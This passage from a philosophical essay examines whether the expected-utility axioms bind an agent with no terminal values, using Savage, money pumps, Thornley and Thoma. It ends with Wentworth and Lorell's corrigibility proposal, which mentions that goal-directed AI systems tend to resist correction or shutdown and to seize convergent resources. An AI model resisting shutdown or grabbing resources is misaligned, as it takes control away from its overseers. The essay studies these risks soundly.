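Others have kept the utility function and studied what properties it must have. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, started from AIXI, an idealised agent Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment a program could generate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses its actions to maximise expected total reward. Wyeth and Hutter replaced the reward with a utility for each history of actions and observations. They required this utility to be continuous, which guarantees that a best policy exists.

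To show what can go wrong otherwise, they described a problem much like Demski's. An agent gets $1-1/t$ for taking a certain action for the first time on day $t$, and nothing if it never takes it. That comes to 0 on day 1, 1/2 on day 2 and 0.99 on day 100. Waiting one more day is always better, but waiting forever is as bad as acting on day 1, so there is no best plan.

A discontinuous utility doesn't always have this effect. In Demski's original problem, any plan that includes pressing the button is a best plan. An agent can also do well when there is no best plan. In discussion with Kosoy, Demski suggested that such agents should aim to limit how much they lose. For example, an agent that acts on day 100 comes within 0.01 of the upper limit on what plans can achieve.

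An agent using logical induction wouldn't put this action off forever either, provided it knew the action's utility. To keep waiting on day $t$, it would have to be more than $1-1/t$ confident that it would act later, so its confidence would have to approach 1. But if it never acts, sound axioms can't prove that it will, and the probability it assigns to a sentence the axioms can't prove converges to a value below 1. So at some point, acting must look better than waiting.

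Wyeth and Hutter's agent also needs a way to value unfinished histories, because some of the programs it considers stop producing observations after a while. One option is to treat the stop as the agent's death and assign a utility to the finite history. The other is to treat it as ignorance about what comes next and assume the worst.

Whether stopping means death or ignorance can change what the agent should do. In one example, the agent chooses a reward of 1 or 2 at each step, and the reward at step $t$ is multiplied by $1/2^t$. Each choice of 2 has a 1/2 chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. Always choosing 1 is worth 1. If stopping means death, always choosing 2 is worth only 2/3. If it means ignorance, the agent can still count on at least 1 for each step after the history stops, because every reward in this environment is 1 or 2. Always choosing 2 is then worth 4/3,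 so the agent should choose 2.

The second option also makes the values easier to approximate. Wyeth and Hutter proved that if utilities are never negative and a program can approximate them from below, then another program can approximate from below the best value an agent can achieve, assuming the worst about unfinished histories. With the first option, this can fail when rewards are negative. But when Kosoy's agent considers the fee, it can only approximate from below. Its total rises towards the right answer, but it has no general way to tell how close the total is.

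## Do preferences among mere means obey the axioms?

If people value everything for what it leads to, every prize in a gamble is a means. The axioms could still hold for such prizes, since none of them refers to ends. But preferences can violate the axioms if the event that decides the prize also affects what the prize is good for, or if the winner has to make plans before learning what they have won.

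### Savage's small worlds

Savage imagined a man called Jones who can spend a thousand dollars on a sedan, spend it on a convertible, or keep it. In the simplest analysis, these are three sure enjoyments. But the convertible is fragile, and Jones will be glad of it only if he gets a long holiday somewhere warm. If someone in his family falls ill, he may wish he had kept the money. So each outcome in the simple analysis is, in a fuller description, an act with uncertain results.

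Savage called the simplified decision a small world and the full one the grand world. In the grand world a person makes a single decision, how to live, though Savage admitted that he was discussing it "tongue in cheek". Each small-world state is a set of grand-world states. Each small-world consequence is a grand-world act, and its utility is the expected utility of that act. Savage showed that if preferences in the small world satisfy his axioms, these utilities are correct but the probabilities may not be.

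Suppose Jones thinks a sunny summer and a wet one are equally likely. A convertible is worth 9 to him in a sunny summer and 3 in a wet one, so overall it is worth 6. Having no car is worth 0 in either case. A friend offers him a choice of two bets. Winning the convertible if the summer is sunny is worth 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, and winning it if the summer is wet is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Someone who describes the prize in both bets as "the convertible", with a utility of 6, can explain these values only by concluding that Jones gives sunshine a probability of 0.75. That conclusion is wrong, because Jones prefers the first bet only because he has more use for a convertible when it's sunny.

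In general, if $h$ is a better consequence than $g$, the probability that the small world gives to an event $B$ is

$$Q(B)=P(B)\,\frac{E(h-g\mid B)}{E(h-g)},$$

where $P$ is the grand-world probability. The two probabilities agree on $B$ when the average advantage of $h$ over $g$ is the same given $B$ as it is overall. Savage called a small world a microcosm if it satisfies the axioms and has the right probabilities, and a pseudo-microcosm if it satisfies the axioms but may have the wrong ones. (His axioms also require states that one can divide very finely, such as the exact number of hours of sunshine.)

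Jones's preferences can also break the axioms. Suppose we add a cash prize worth 5 whatever the weather. Jones prefers the convertible to the cash, but would prefer the cash if he knew the summer would be wet. Under one of Savage's axioms, learning about an event mustn't change the preference order of two consequences, so this small world isn't even a pseudo-microcosm.

None of this happens if someone decides the prize by drawing a numbered ticket from a drum. For an ordinary person, the number on the ticket makes no difference to anything except the prize. The convertible is therefore worth 6 whichever ticket wins it, and the small world has the right probabilities. Savage thought people were unlikely to mistake a pseudo-microcosm for a microcosm, but he couldn't find a way to check without taking the grand world "much too seriously". Two prizes whose values don't vary across grand-world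 states would be enough to fix the probabilities. Someone who thinks everything is a means may doubt that such prizes exist, but they don't need them for gambles on tickets.

Savage noted that a prize is, strictly speaking, an opportunity to choose among acts, as when a cash prize lets the winner choose among many purchases. He thought it was good enough, at least in a first attempt, to let the best of those acts stand for the prize. This works if someone can choose after learning which prize they have won, but not if they have to choose before.

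### Packing for Oslo or Rome

A trip to Oslo or Rome is worth 10 to a traveller with the right clothes and 0 to one with the wrong clothes. The traveller must pack before a draw decides the destination. If either city is certain, they pack warm clothes for Oslo or light clothes for Rome, and the trip is worth 10. But if each city has an even chance, whatever they pack has an even chance of being wrong, so the gamble is worth 5.

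This breaks the independence axiom. Oslo and Rome are equally good, so mixing each of them half and half with Rome should give two equally good gambles. But Rome mixed with Rome is still Rome, worth 10, while Oslo mixed with Rome is worth 5. The violation persists without a tie. If Oslo with the right clothes were worth 11, the traveller would prefer Oslo to Rome, but would also prefer Rome to an even chance of either city, which would be worth only 5.5.

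The traveller is being sensible, since they maximise expected utility over combinations of clothes and city. The axiom fails only because describing an outcome as "Oslo" leaves out the clothes. If the draw comes before packing, they can pack for whichever city is drawn, and the even chance is worth 10.

Let $p_i$ be the probability of prize $i$, and let $u(a,i)$ be what that prize is worth to someone who has adopted plan $a$. If they have to adopt the plan before they learn which prize they have won, the value of the gamble is

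$$V(p)=\max_a\sum_i p_i\,u(a,i).$$

For the traveller, this gives:

| chance of Oslo | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pack for Oslo | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| pack for Rome | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| value of the gamble | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |

On a graph, each plan is a straight line, as expected utility requires. The value of the gamble follows whichever line is higher, which makes a V. It is convex in the probabilities, meaning that it never rises above the straight line between two of its points. For any gambles $p$ and $q$ and any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

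$$V(\lambda p+(1-\lambda)q)\le\lambda V(p)+(1-\lambda)V(q).$$

The left side uses a single plan for both gambles, while the right side uses the best plan for each. Leaving aside $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=1$, the two sides are equal exactly when some plan is best for both gambles. For example, packing for Rome is best whenever the chance of Oslo is between 0 and 1/2, so gambles in that range satisfy independence among themselves. A suitcase of layers worth 7 in either city would raise the value of an even chance of each city from 5 to 7, and clothes worth 10 in either city would make every gamble worth 10. So independence fails here to the extent that committing to a plan too early loses value.

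An induced preference is a preference among means, derived from the best use one could make of each. The usual example in economics is a preference among uncertain incomes, derived from what people want to consume. Kreps and Porteus found in *Temporal von Neumann-Morgenstern and Induced Preferences* (1979) that such preferences typically can't be represented by expected utility. Mark Machina also studied them in *Temporal risk and the nature of induced preferences* (1984).

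Having to plan early can even lead to Allais's choices. Suppose someone values every hundred dollars at 1. The draw for the money is next month, but they have to decide today whether to book a sailing course. Booking adds 2 if they win enough to pay for the course and subtracts 20 if they win nothing. With 2,400 dollars for certain, they book, for a total of 26. The gamble with a 1% chance of nothing is worth 25.87 if they book and 24.09 if they don't, so they take the sure money. In the second choice, both options will probably pay nothing, so they don't book. A 33% chance of 2,500 dollars is then worth 8.25 and a 34% chance of 2,400 dollars is worth 8.16, so they choose the larger prize. If they could book after the draw, they would choose the gamble in the first case too, since it would be worth 26.07. This doesn't justify making Allais's choices when the money would be paid on the spot.

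Planning can't explain some violations of independence. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* discusses an example of Machina's in which a mother has one treat and two children, and would rather toss a coin for it than simply give it to either child. A convex value function never ranks a mixture above all its components, so a need to plan before the toss can't explain her preference. Her concern for fairness can explain it if "Abbie gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abbie gets the treat because her mother picked her". We can test whether the traveller's case is different by changing when the draw happens. The traveller no longer objects to the even chance if the draw comes before packing, while the mother prefers the coin toss whenever it happens.

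### Writing more into the prize

The obvious repair is to distinguish gambles by when the agent learns the result. Kreps and Porteus (1978) developed such a theory in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*. Two lotteries with the same final chances can be different objects of choice because one resolves earlier. The traveller can then, without contradiction, value an even chance of Oslo or Rome at 10 if they learn the result before packing and at 5 if they learn it afterwards.

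Kreps and Porteus noted in 1979 that the 1978 theory can explain the advantage of early news to the traveller, but not why independence also fails among gambles that all resolve after packing. The theory keeps independence for gambles that resolve at the same time.

The theory does work when the plan affects how much the prizes are worth but not which is better. Ergin and Sarver (2015), in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, describe a student who may get into either of two schools and has to choose where to live. She prefers school b wherever she lives, but she would like to live near the school she ends up at. Suppose the combinations are worth:

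| | school a | school b |
|---|---|---|
| live near a | 6 | 8 |
| live near b | 2 | 10 |

If each school is equally likely and she has to choose a house before she finds out, she should live near school a, which is worth 7 on average. If she finds out first, the average is 8, so finding out early is worth 1 to her. But a higher chance of school b is better for her whichever house she chooses, so her ranking of gambles between the two schools satisfies independence as long as she finds out at the same time in all of them. The traveller has no fixed ranking of Oslo and Rome, because which is better depends on what is in the suitcase.

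To repair the traveller's case, we also have to include the clothes in the prize. This makes four prizes, since each city can come with warm or light clothes. Oslo with warm clothes and Rome with light clothes are worth 10, and the other two are worth 0. Packing warm clothes before the draw gives an even chance of 10 or 0, which is worth 5, as independence requires. Packing to suit the city after the draw gives an even chance of two prizes that are both worth 10. Learning the city early helps because it makes this second gamble available.

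The drawback is that the descriptions grow. "Oslo with warm clothes" is worth 10 only on some assumption about the rest of the trip. The traveller may also have to decide before the draw whether to buy opera tickets, learn some Norwegian or invite a friend who hates the cold. Each of these choices has to go into the prize if the best decision depends on the destination. The traveller's choices after arrival can matter too, if they depend on something else the traveller doesn't know yet. The description "a bathing suit" grew into "I bring a bathing suit to the beach" in the same way, and the process leads towards complete outcomes.

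It's also hard to know which choices to include, because some may be invisible. Ergin and Sarver consider someone who might get a promotion in a few years. They have an obvious reason to want the result now if knowing it would let them adjust their spending. But someone with no savings who can't borrow might still want to know. We could call this a taste for early news, which the 1978 theory allows. Ergin and Sarver proved that any preference for early news that satisfies their other axioms can also be represented as if the person takes a hidden action in the meantime, such as choosing furniture to suit their future income or preparing themselves mentally.

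Experiments can narrow this down but may not settle it. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) had people choose between lotteries over an effort task and time watching YouTube, rather than lotteries over money. They reasoned that early news about income helps people plan, whereas by the time people learn what they will consume, they can no longer change it. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time Consistency Temporal Resolution and Separation*, similarly distinguish the planning value of early news about income from a "pure psychic preference" about when to learn what one will consume. But a person who dreads the effort task may still want time to get used to the idea. Someone who denies terminal value can always suggest that early news is useful in a way like this, and people's choices between lotteries won't prove them wrong.

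The prizes don't always have to be complete outcomes. They only need to be described in enough detail that the best choice in any decision the agent must make before the draw doesn't depend on the result. If the draw also makes no difference to what the prizes are worth, as with Savage's tickets, an agent that maximises expected utility in the grand world will satisfy independence in the small world. The prizes can still be means. For example, the traveller may want to be in Oslo with warm clothes only because they have a job interview there, and want the job only for the money.

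But an agent may never reach such a description. Savage contrasted two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "Cross that bridge when you come to it". *Making decisions in large worlds* explains that a small world is one where you can always look before you leap, while a large world has some bridges you can't cross until you come to them. A traveller who doesn't know what choices a year in Oslo would bring can't include those choices in the description of the prize. And if each thing is a means to another without end, there may always be another choice to make before the next piece of news, in which case independence fails at every level of description.

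Another way to handle such preferences is to give up the axiom among the means instead of making the prizes bigger. In *Inter-Temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice*, Kraus and Sagi (1999) derived a theory for agents whose tastes may change. It allows induced preferences that expected utility doesn't, and reduces to the 1978 theory if tastes stay the same.

### "It is Oslo" and "I am told now that it is Oslo"

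In Jeffrey's theory, "the destination is Oslo" is a different event from "I am told now that the destination is Oslo". The traveller's preferences are consistent once we distinguish these events.

Suppose each city has an even chance and the traveller has a 20% chance of hearing the result before packing, whichever city it is. If they don't hear, they think they are equally likely to pack for either city. The events about Oslo then have these numbers, and the events about Rome have the same ones:

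| | probability | desirability |
|---|---|---|
| I am told now that it is Oslo | 0.1 | 10 |
| it is Oslo and I am not told now | 0.4 | 5 |
| it is Oslo | 0.5 | 6 |

The 6 comes from the averaging rule, since (0.1 × 10 + 0.4 × 5) / 0.5 = 6. "It is Oslo", "it is Rome" and "it is Oslo or Rome" are all worth 6. Being told now that it is Oslo, being told now that it is Rome, and being told now which it is are all worth 10. In both cases, the "or" is worth the average of its parts. The conflict arose because we compared a trip the traveller knows about with one they don't, and called both "Oslo".

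This also means we have to be careful about calling desirability the value of news. If someone rings before the traveller packs and says "Oslo", the traveller's prospects rise to 10, not 6, because they can now pack warm clothes. They have learned that the destination is Oslo and also that they know it in time. The rule for learning gives the right answer only if we include both facts. "It is Oslo and I am not told now" has a desirability of 5, but nobody could give the traveller that news before they pack without making it false.

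The 5 depends on what the traveller expects to pack. If they were certain to pack warm clothes unless they heard otherwise, "it is Oslo and I am not told now" would be worth 10, and "it is Rome and I am not told now" would be worth 0. Jeffrey's theory therefore averages over what the agent thinks it will do, while the formula for induced preferences assumes it will adopt the best plan. With a 70% chance of Oslo and no news, the best plan is to pack warm clothes, which is worth 7, but a traveller who expects to grab one of two suitcases in the dark should value the trip at only 5.

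According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi both argued that people shouldn't assign probabilities to the acts they are deliberating about. If they are right, "it is Oslo" has no desirability while the traveller is deciding what to pack. "It is Oslo and I have warm clothes" can still be worth 10, but the traveller has to go back to the four detailed prizes.

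If we allow such probabilities, Jeffrey's theory lets the traveller use short and long descriptions together, since the value of a short one is always an average of the values of the long ones. Savage came close to this when he remarked in a technical note that it would be more general and elegant to define a small world by a class of events, without any states. In Jeffrey's theory, a smaller class of events takes its probabilities and desirabilities directly from the larger one. "The summer is sunny" therefore keeps its probability of 0.5 however we describe the convertible, though someone who knew only how Jones ranks events might be unable to work out that probability.

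## Why obey the axioms if nothing is valued for its own sake?

The traveller who has to pack before the draw breaks the independence axiom and is no worse off. Yet the usual defence of the axioms is that anyone who breaks them can end up worse off by their own standards. We normally judge whether someone is worse off by what they ultimately want. If an agent wants nothing for its own sake, a defender of the axioms has to find some other loss that the agent would recognise.

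### Paying to go in circles

Arbital's *Coherence theorems* illustrates the standard argument, the money pump, with pizza. An agent prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. It starts with a slice of pineapple and pays a penny to swap it for onion. Then it swaps the onion for mushroom and the mushroom for pineapple, both for free. It now has the slice it started with and one penny less.

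Steve Omohundro's version suits our question better than the pizza one, because people tend to like pizza for itself. In it, someone prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and wastes a lot of money on taxis. Suppose she is a consultant who cares where she is only because of the clients she can meet there, and wants clients only for their fees. She would pay up to 80 dollars for each move, and the fares are 60, 20 and 50 dollars. If she starts in San Jose with 1,300 dollars, she has 1,170 when she returns after one round and nothing after ten.

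A round trip leaves the consultant worse off by her own values, even though money is also only a means for her. She values more money above less in every city she visits, and after the trip nothing has changed except that she has less of it. Anyone who can be pumped must value some things above others. An agent with bounded, discounted values and no rewards would give money a value of zero, so it couldn't lose by paying, but it would also have no preference among the cities and would never call a taxi.

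The philosopher Johanna Thoma raises a problem for this reply. Whatever someone with cyclic preferences ends up with, they would have preferred something else. If the consultant stays in San Jose, she would rather have gone to San Francisco. So it can't always be a fault to end up with something less preferred, and her preference for 1,300 dollars in San Jose over 1,170 dollars in San Jose is just one more preference. Thoma thinks that to explain why this preference matters more than the others, we have to appeal to something more basic than preferences between whole outcomes, such as a desire for money.

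The consultant can want more money without wanting it for its own sake. Whether she likes San Francisco depends on what she compares it with, but she prefers more money wherever she is. A round trip seems wasteful if it uses up something she values at every stage and brings her nothing. Other people could answer that they enjoyed the ride, as they do when they pay for a carousel and get off where they got on. She can't give that answer if she values nothing for its own sake. She would have to name some effect of the trip, such as meeting a client on the way, and then she wouldn't be quite back where she started.

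The argument fails if money is useful to her only for these taxis, because spending it on fares then loses her nothing. Hardly anyone values money so narrowly, and it is even harder to value time that way. Arbital points out that an agent might also spend time and effort on its swaps. Someone planning a trip at home could choose San Francisco, switch to Oakland because it is better, switch again to San Jose because it is better still, and then remember that they prefer San Francisco to San Jose. They would have less time left for whatever they meant to do next.

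So it is enough that the agent values money at every stage, as long as it has some use for money outside the cycle. This gives it a reason to avoid cyclic preferences, but not yet a reason to satisfy the other axioms.

### Losses that someone has to supply

The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem seems to give a stronger reason to obey the axioms. It concerns strategies, which are rules for what to do after each possible observation. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one.

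Suppose a farmer can cover his apple trees at a cost of 2. Frost on uncovered trees costs him 10. The forecast is right four times out of five, whether or not there is going to be frost. If he covers the trees only after a warning, his average loss on a frosty night is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6. We can work out the other losses in the same way:

| strategy | average loss if frost | average loss if no frost |
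|---|---|---|
| always cover | 2 | 2 |
| cover only after a warning | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| never cover | 10 | 0 |
| cover only if there is no warning | 8.4 | 1.6 |

Following the forecast dominates doing the opposite. The other three strategies aren't dominated, and each is best for some probability of frost. Never covering is best if that probability is below about 6%, following the forecast is best from there up to 50%, and always covering is best above 50%. Roughly, Wald proved in general that if a strategy isn't dominated, we can describe the agent as starting with consistent probabilities, updating them on what it observes, and minimising its expected loss.

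The theorem works for any losses, whatever the reason for them, so the farmer may want the apples for money and the money for a tractor. But he has to specify the losses himself. If a cider maker will pay nearly full price for frosted apples, so that frost costs only 1, never covering the trees dominates every other strategy. The farmer therefore can't tell which strategies are wasteful until he knows what the apples are for. If they are for something that is also a means, he has to know what that is for, or settle for an estimate of its value, as a chess program does when it counts rooks.

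Once he has settled on some losses, the theorem gives him a good reason to have consistent beliefs about frost. It doesn't justify valuing a gamble at its average, because the table assumes this from the start. The 3.6 is a weighted average of a loss of 2 and a loss of 10, and someone who hates large losses might not think it summarizes them fairly.

### Do any theorems force the axioms?

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have often claimed that "coherence theorems" show that an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that there are no such theorems.

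He went through the ones that people cite. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey don't mention dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments show that people with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that lose money for certain, but they restrict only beliefs. Wald's theorem does mention dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive. (Wentworth and Lorell's toy theorem, which Thornley didn't discuss, assumes that only final states matter.)

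The remaining arguments for the axioms are money pumps. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* uses them to defend completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Thornley replied that these are arguments with debatable premises, not theorems. He also noted that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so the defence depends heavily on whether an agent with incomplete preferences can be money-pumped.

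Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, her preferences have a gap, which completeness forbids. If she owns the egg, she can swap it for the album, then swap the album and a dollar for the egg. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but together they leave her with the egg and one dollar less.

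But her preferences don't force her to make both swaps. Thornley suggested a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the egg, she would refuse to take it back with a dollar missing, so she can keep the gaps in her preferences without losing the dollar. He showed that this policy never requires her to act against her preferences if she knows what offers are coming, can predict her own choices, and her strict preferences are transitive.

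The main reply was that all theorems have assumptions, and that nobody should expect a summary in plain English to list them all. The critic who made this reply also offered a theorem about an agent that has a price for moving from any world to any other, and that can't lose money through any series of moves that ends where it began. If such an agent would pay to move from A to B and from B to C, it must demand money to move from C back to A. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem, but it only rules out cycles, which is much weaker than requiring agents to maximise expected utility. The critic also acknowledged that the theorem assumes complete preferences, since the agent has a price for every move. By the end, the two largely agreed about what has been proved, so Thornley's objection stands on the mathematics. They disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a mistake.

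It's not clear whether an agent without terminal values would have more or fewer gaps than other people. The album is hard to compare with the egg partly because its owner doesn't want it for anything it leads to. If she meant to sell both, she could compare the prices, and an extra dollar would settle the matter. But two means may lead to different things, such as Norwegian lessons to a job in Oslo and a boat to a summer of fishing. To compare the lessons with the boat, she has to compare the job with the summer, and if she wants those for further things, she has to compare the further things too. Unless both chains lead to the same thing at some point, she may never have a basis for comparison, and she doesn't need to invent one to avoid being money-pumped.

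### Is the theory about means at all?

These arguments treat the axioms as advice on how to avoid waste. Hampton (1994), in *The Failure of Expected-Utility Theory as a Theory of Reason*, asked whether that is the right way to understand them. She found that for David Gauthier, the theory spells out the idea that reason's only role is instrumental, whereas for Savage, on her reading, it is a non-instrumental account of the form that reasoning must take. Thoma mentions a view close to Savage's, that the axioms express what it is to have coherent ends.

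The axioms look more like rules of coherence than rules of instrumental reason. Transitivity restricts which preferences someone may have together, while instrumental reason is supposed to take people's ends as given. Hampton rejected the instrumental reading for this sort of reason. In *Expected Utility Theory and Consequentialism* (1998), she considered the defence that the theory tells people how to pursue one preference when they have many others. She replied that people violate some of the axioms in ways that seem perfectly reasonable, so the theory fails even as an account of how they ought to reason about means. She thought the underlying problem was that the theory is "too consequentialist".

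Someone who denies terminal value thinks people have no ends, so they needn't worry that the axioms interfere with them. They can ask of any preference what it is good for. But they do need the axioms to be good advice about means, and Hampton denied that they are.

Thalos (2017), in *Expectational v. Instrumental Reasoning*, made a related argument using a bet that Paul Samuelson offered a colleague. The colleague would win 200 dollars or lose 100 on the toss of a fair coin. He refused, but said he would take a hundred such bets together. Samuelson claimed that this was inconsistent with expected utility theory. Thalos objected that Samuelson's proof assumes the colleague could stop partway through, whereas the colleague might have been offering to commit himself to all hundred.

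Samuelson's result holds even if the colleague can't stop partway through the series. If he would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth the series could bring him to, then each added bet lowers his expected utility, so a hundred bets are worse than ninety-nine, and so on down to none. But if he might accept the bet when he was a few thousand dollars richer, the theory allows him to refuse one bet and accept a hundred. Either way, his answers make sense, because he has an even chance of losing money on one bet and less than one chance in 2,000 of losing money on a hundred. Thalos concludes that we should judge decisions by how they combine over a lifetime, as when someone who skips brushing their teeth one night has to consider the effect on the habit. Savage's grand world, in which a person makes one decision about how to live, allows this in principle, though hardly anyone applies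 the theory that way.

### A cautious Cookie Monster

The independence axiom rules out preferences that depend on the overall shape of a gamble. *On The Independence Axiom* compares it to Euclid's fifth postulate, because one can drop it and still have a consistent theory. An agent that satisfies the other three axioms can rank all gambles, but needn't rank them by expected utility.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory of this kind. She keeps utilities and probabilities and changes only the rule for combining them. If a gamble gives a better outcome $y$ with probability $p$ and a worse outcome $x$ otherwise, its value is

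$$u(x)+r(p)\,[u(y)-u(x)],$$

where $r$ represents the agent's attitude to risk. If $r(p)=p$, this is ordinary expected utility. If $r(p)=p^2$, the agent is cautious, and values every gamble as if it would be played twice and only the worse result would count. With that $r$, and a utility of 1 for every dollar, Samuelson's single bet is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, but a hundred of them are worth about 4,150. So this agent would give both of the colleague's answers.

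Thoma (2018), in *Instrumental rationality without separability*, asks whether such an agent is making a mistake. She imagines a Cookie Monster that wants only cookies and likes them all equally. It can keep 40 cookies or give them up for an even chance of 100. If it is as cautious as the agent above, it values the gamble at only 25 cookies, so it keeps the 40. An expected utility maximiser who valued each cookie at 1 would value the gamble at 50 and take it. Thoma thinks either choice could be rational, because wanting cookies doesn't settle how much risk to take for them.

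The usual argument against the cautious Monster gives it a series of choices. Suppose it gets 100 cookies if a coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it can take 40 cookies, or toss again for 100 or nothing. Before the first toss, the plans are worth

$$\text{take the 40:}\quad 40+0.5^2\times 60=55,$$

$$\text{toss again:}\quad 0.75^2\times 100=56.25.$$

So it would like to toss again if the coin lands heads. But once the coin has landed heads, the second toss is worth 25, and the agent would rather have the 40. The economist Peter Hammond argued in 1988 that a rational agent should avoid such conflicts. He thought it should choose the gamble it likes best among those still open at each point, taking into account how it will choose later. It should also end up doing what it would have chosen if it had settled everything at the start. Under some technical assumptions, only agents that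 satisfy independence can always do both.

Thoma replies that the answer depends on whether the Monster cares about gambles for their own sake. Suppose it does. If its ends are the gambles it likes best among those still open, it should take the 40 cookies after heads, because the original gamble is no longer available. If it still cares about the original gamble as a whole, it should toss again. If it cares about both, it should find a compromise. It has no reason in any of these cases to satisfy both of Hammond's requirements.

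Letting gambles count as ends also has a drawback. Someone who loves certainty enough might prefer 9 cookies for sure to a coin toss between 10 and 11, and we couldn't call this irrational, even though the toss would give them more cookies whichever way the coin landed. Thoma therefore thinks that anyone who wants general rules for choosing between gambles should count only attitudes to outcomes as ends.

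Suppose the Monster cares about gambles only for the cookies they may bring. Before the first toss, it could give up one cookie from its jar to bind itself to toss again after heads. That would leave it with a gamble worth 55.25, which is better than the 55 it expects if it doesn't bind itself and takes the 40, so it makes the trade. This is a mistake even if only cookies matter, because the Monster could have kept the cookie and tossed again anyway, and would then have had one more cookie however the coins landed.

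The Monster can avoid the mistake and stay cautious. It can keep the cookie and toss again after heads, though by then it would rather take the 40, or it can keep the cookie and take the 40. Either way, it acts against one of its preferences between gambles. Gustafsson objects that this seems irrational in itself, and that if the Monster changes its preferences instead, we haven't defended the ones it had. Thoma answers that if only outcomes count, preferences between gambles aren't ends, so the Monster doesn't frustrate any end by going against them.

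### Caution without ends

If nothing has terminal value, gambles can't be valued for their own sake. Certainty might still be useful because it helps people plan, but an agent couldn't accept fewer cookies for the sake of certainty itself. The remaining possibility is that gambles matter only for what they lead to. In Thoma's argument about this possibility, cookies are valued as an end, so we have to replace them with something like money, which the agent values at every stage but only for its uses.

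An agent that pays a dollar to bind itself ends up a dollar poorer however the coins land, and in every case it would rather have kept the dollar. This is a loss in the same sense as the consultant's taxi fares. So the rule against choosing dominated gambles can still be defended, provided the agent values the money for something outside the series of choices. The agent can also avoid the loss in the way Thoma describes. Its preference for 40 dollars over the toss is only a view about which is more useful, and it has no reason to act on that view when doing so wastes money.

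The uses of money don't settle how cautious the agent should be. If it needs 100 dollars for the last train home and can do nothing useful with 40, it should certainly toss, but only because the train makes 100 dollars so much better than 40. If both sums are useful, the agent still has to decide how much risk to take for the better use, and it faces the same question about whatever that use leads to. Thoma's Monster faces the question for the last time when it gets to cookies, and there is no single right answer there. An agent without terminal values keeps facing it, and nothing at any point requires the answer that independence gives.

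We can still defend two requirements. The agent should avoid cyclic preferences, and it should avoid gambles that leave it with less of what it values at every stage, whatever happens. The defence of completeness fails because the agent can protect itself with Thornley's policy. Full transitivity requires more than the absence of cycles, and Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity and continuity both depend on completeness. Independence has no defence even if we grant completeness.

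The averaging axiom in Jeffrey's theory is open to the same doubts. Suppose the cautious agent will get either 25 dollars or a coin toss for 100, and thinks they are equally likely. Each is worth 25 dollars to it. But the news that it will get one or the other is worth only 0.75² × 25 + 0.25² × 75 = 18.75, while the averaging axiom requires 25. A trader could buy the prospect from the agent for 19 dollars, wait until the agent learns which of the two it is, and sell it back for 24. The agent would then have what it was going to get anyway, minus 5 dollars. It could avoid this loss by not selling, by selling and refusing to buy back, or by adopting the averaging rule, which would remove the temptation to make both trades. Thoma likewise argues that adopting independence is one good way to avoid such losses, though not the only one.

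## What would an agent with only instrumental goals do?

Some researchers would like to build an artificial agent that wants nothing for its own sake, because they think it would be safer. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, proposed this as a route to corrigibility, roughly an AI system's willingness to let people correct it, change its goals or switch it off. An agent with a goal of its own usually has a reason to resist, since it will achieve less of that goal once it is switched off. Wentworth and Lorell thought an agent might lack this reason if all its goals were instrumental, like buying cocoa powder to make a cake.

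### The cake and the restaurant

Someone whose only goal is to bake one chocolate cake doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done, or if the leftover eggs end up on the floor. But if they find before baking that they have no cocoa powder and go out to buy some, the oven and the eggs matter a great deal, because cocoa is useless to them without both. Without having to be told, they want cocoa only if getting it doesn't ruin the other things the cake needs.

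Next, suppose a chef cares only about the long-term success of a restaurant, and a customer orders a chocolate cake. The cake is now a means to that success. The chef doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so the chef should avoid wasting ingredients or breaking tools that another dish might need. Other chefs share the kitchen, and if the chef takes some eggs, they should put the rest back where the others will look, or tell them where the eggs are. So a chef who bakes the cake as a means has reasons to be tidy, predictable and open about what they are doing.

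Clean plates, counter space and money are useful for almost anything one might do in a restaurant. Writers on AI risk call such things convergent instrumental goals and usually worry about them, because an agent with almost any goal has a reason to seize them. Someone who wanted only a cake might take every clean plate in the building, whereas a chef who wants the restaurant to do well leaves plates for the others and wipes down the counter when there is time.

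This good behaviour extends only to colleagues. Wentworth and Lorell admitted that the chef might be willing to ruin a taxi driver in another city. But if people everywhere need much the same few things for most of their plans, an agent that avoided interfering with those things would stay out of most people's way without knowing what they wanted, whatever its own highest goal was. So Wentworth and Lorell asked, "do we even need the terminal goal at all?" A capable mind has to handle subgoals anyway, and perhaps its highest goals could be of the same kind. They expected such an agent to keep clear of other people's plans, act predictably, and make it easy for anyone to find out what it was doing.

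### Who owns the restaurant?

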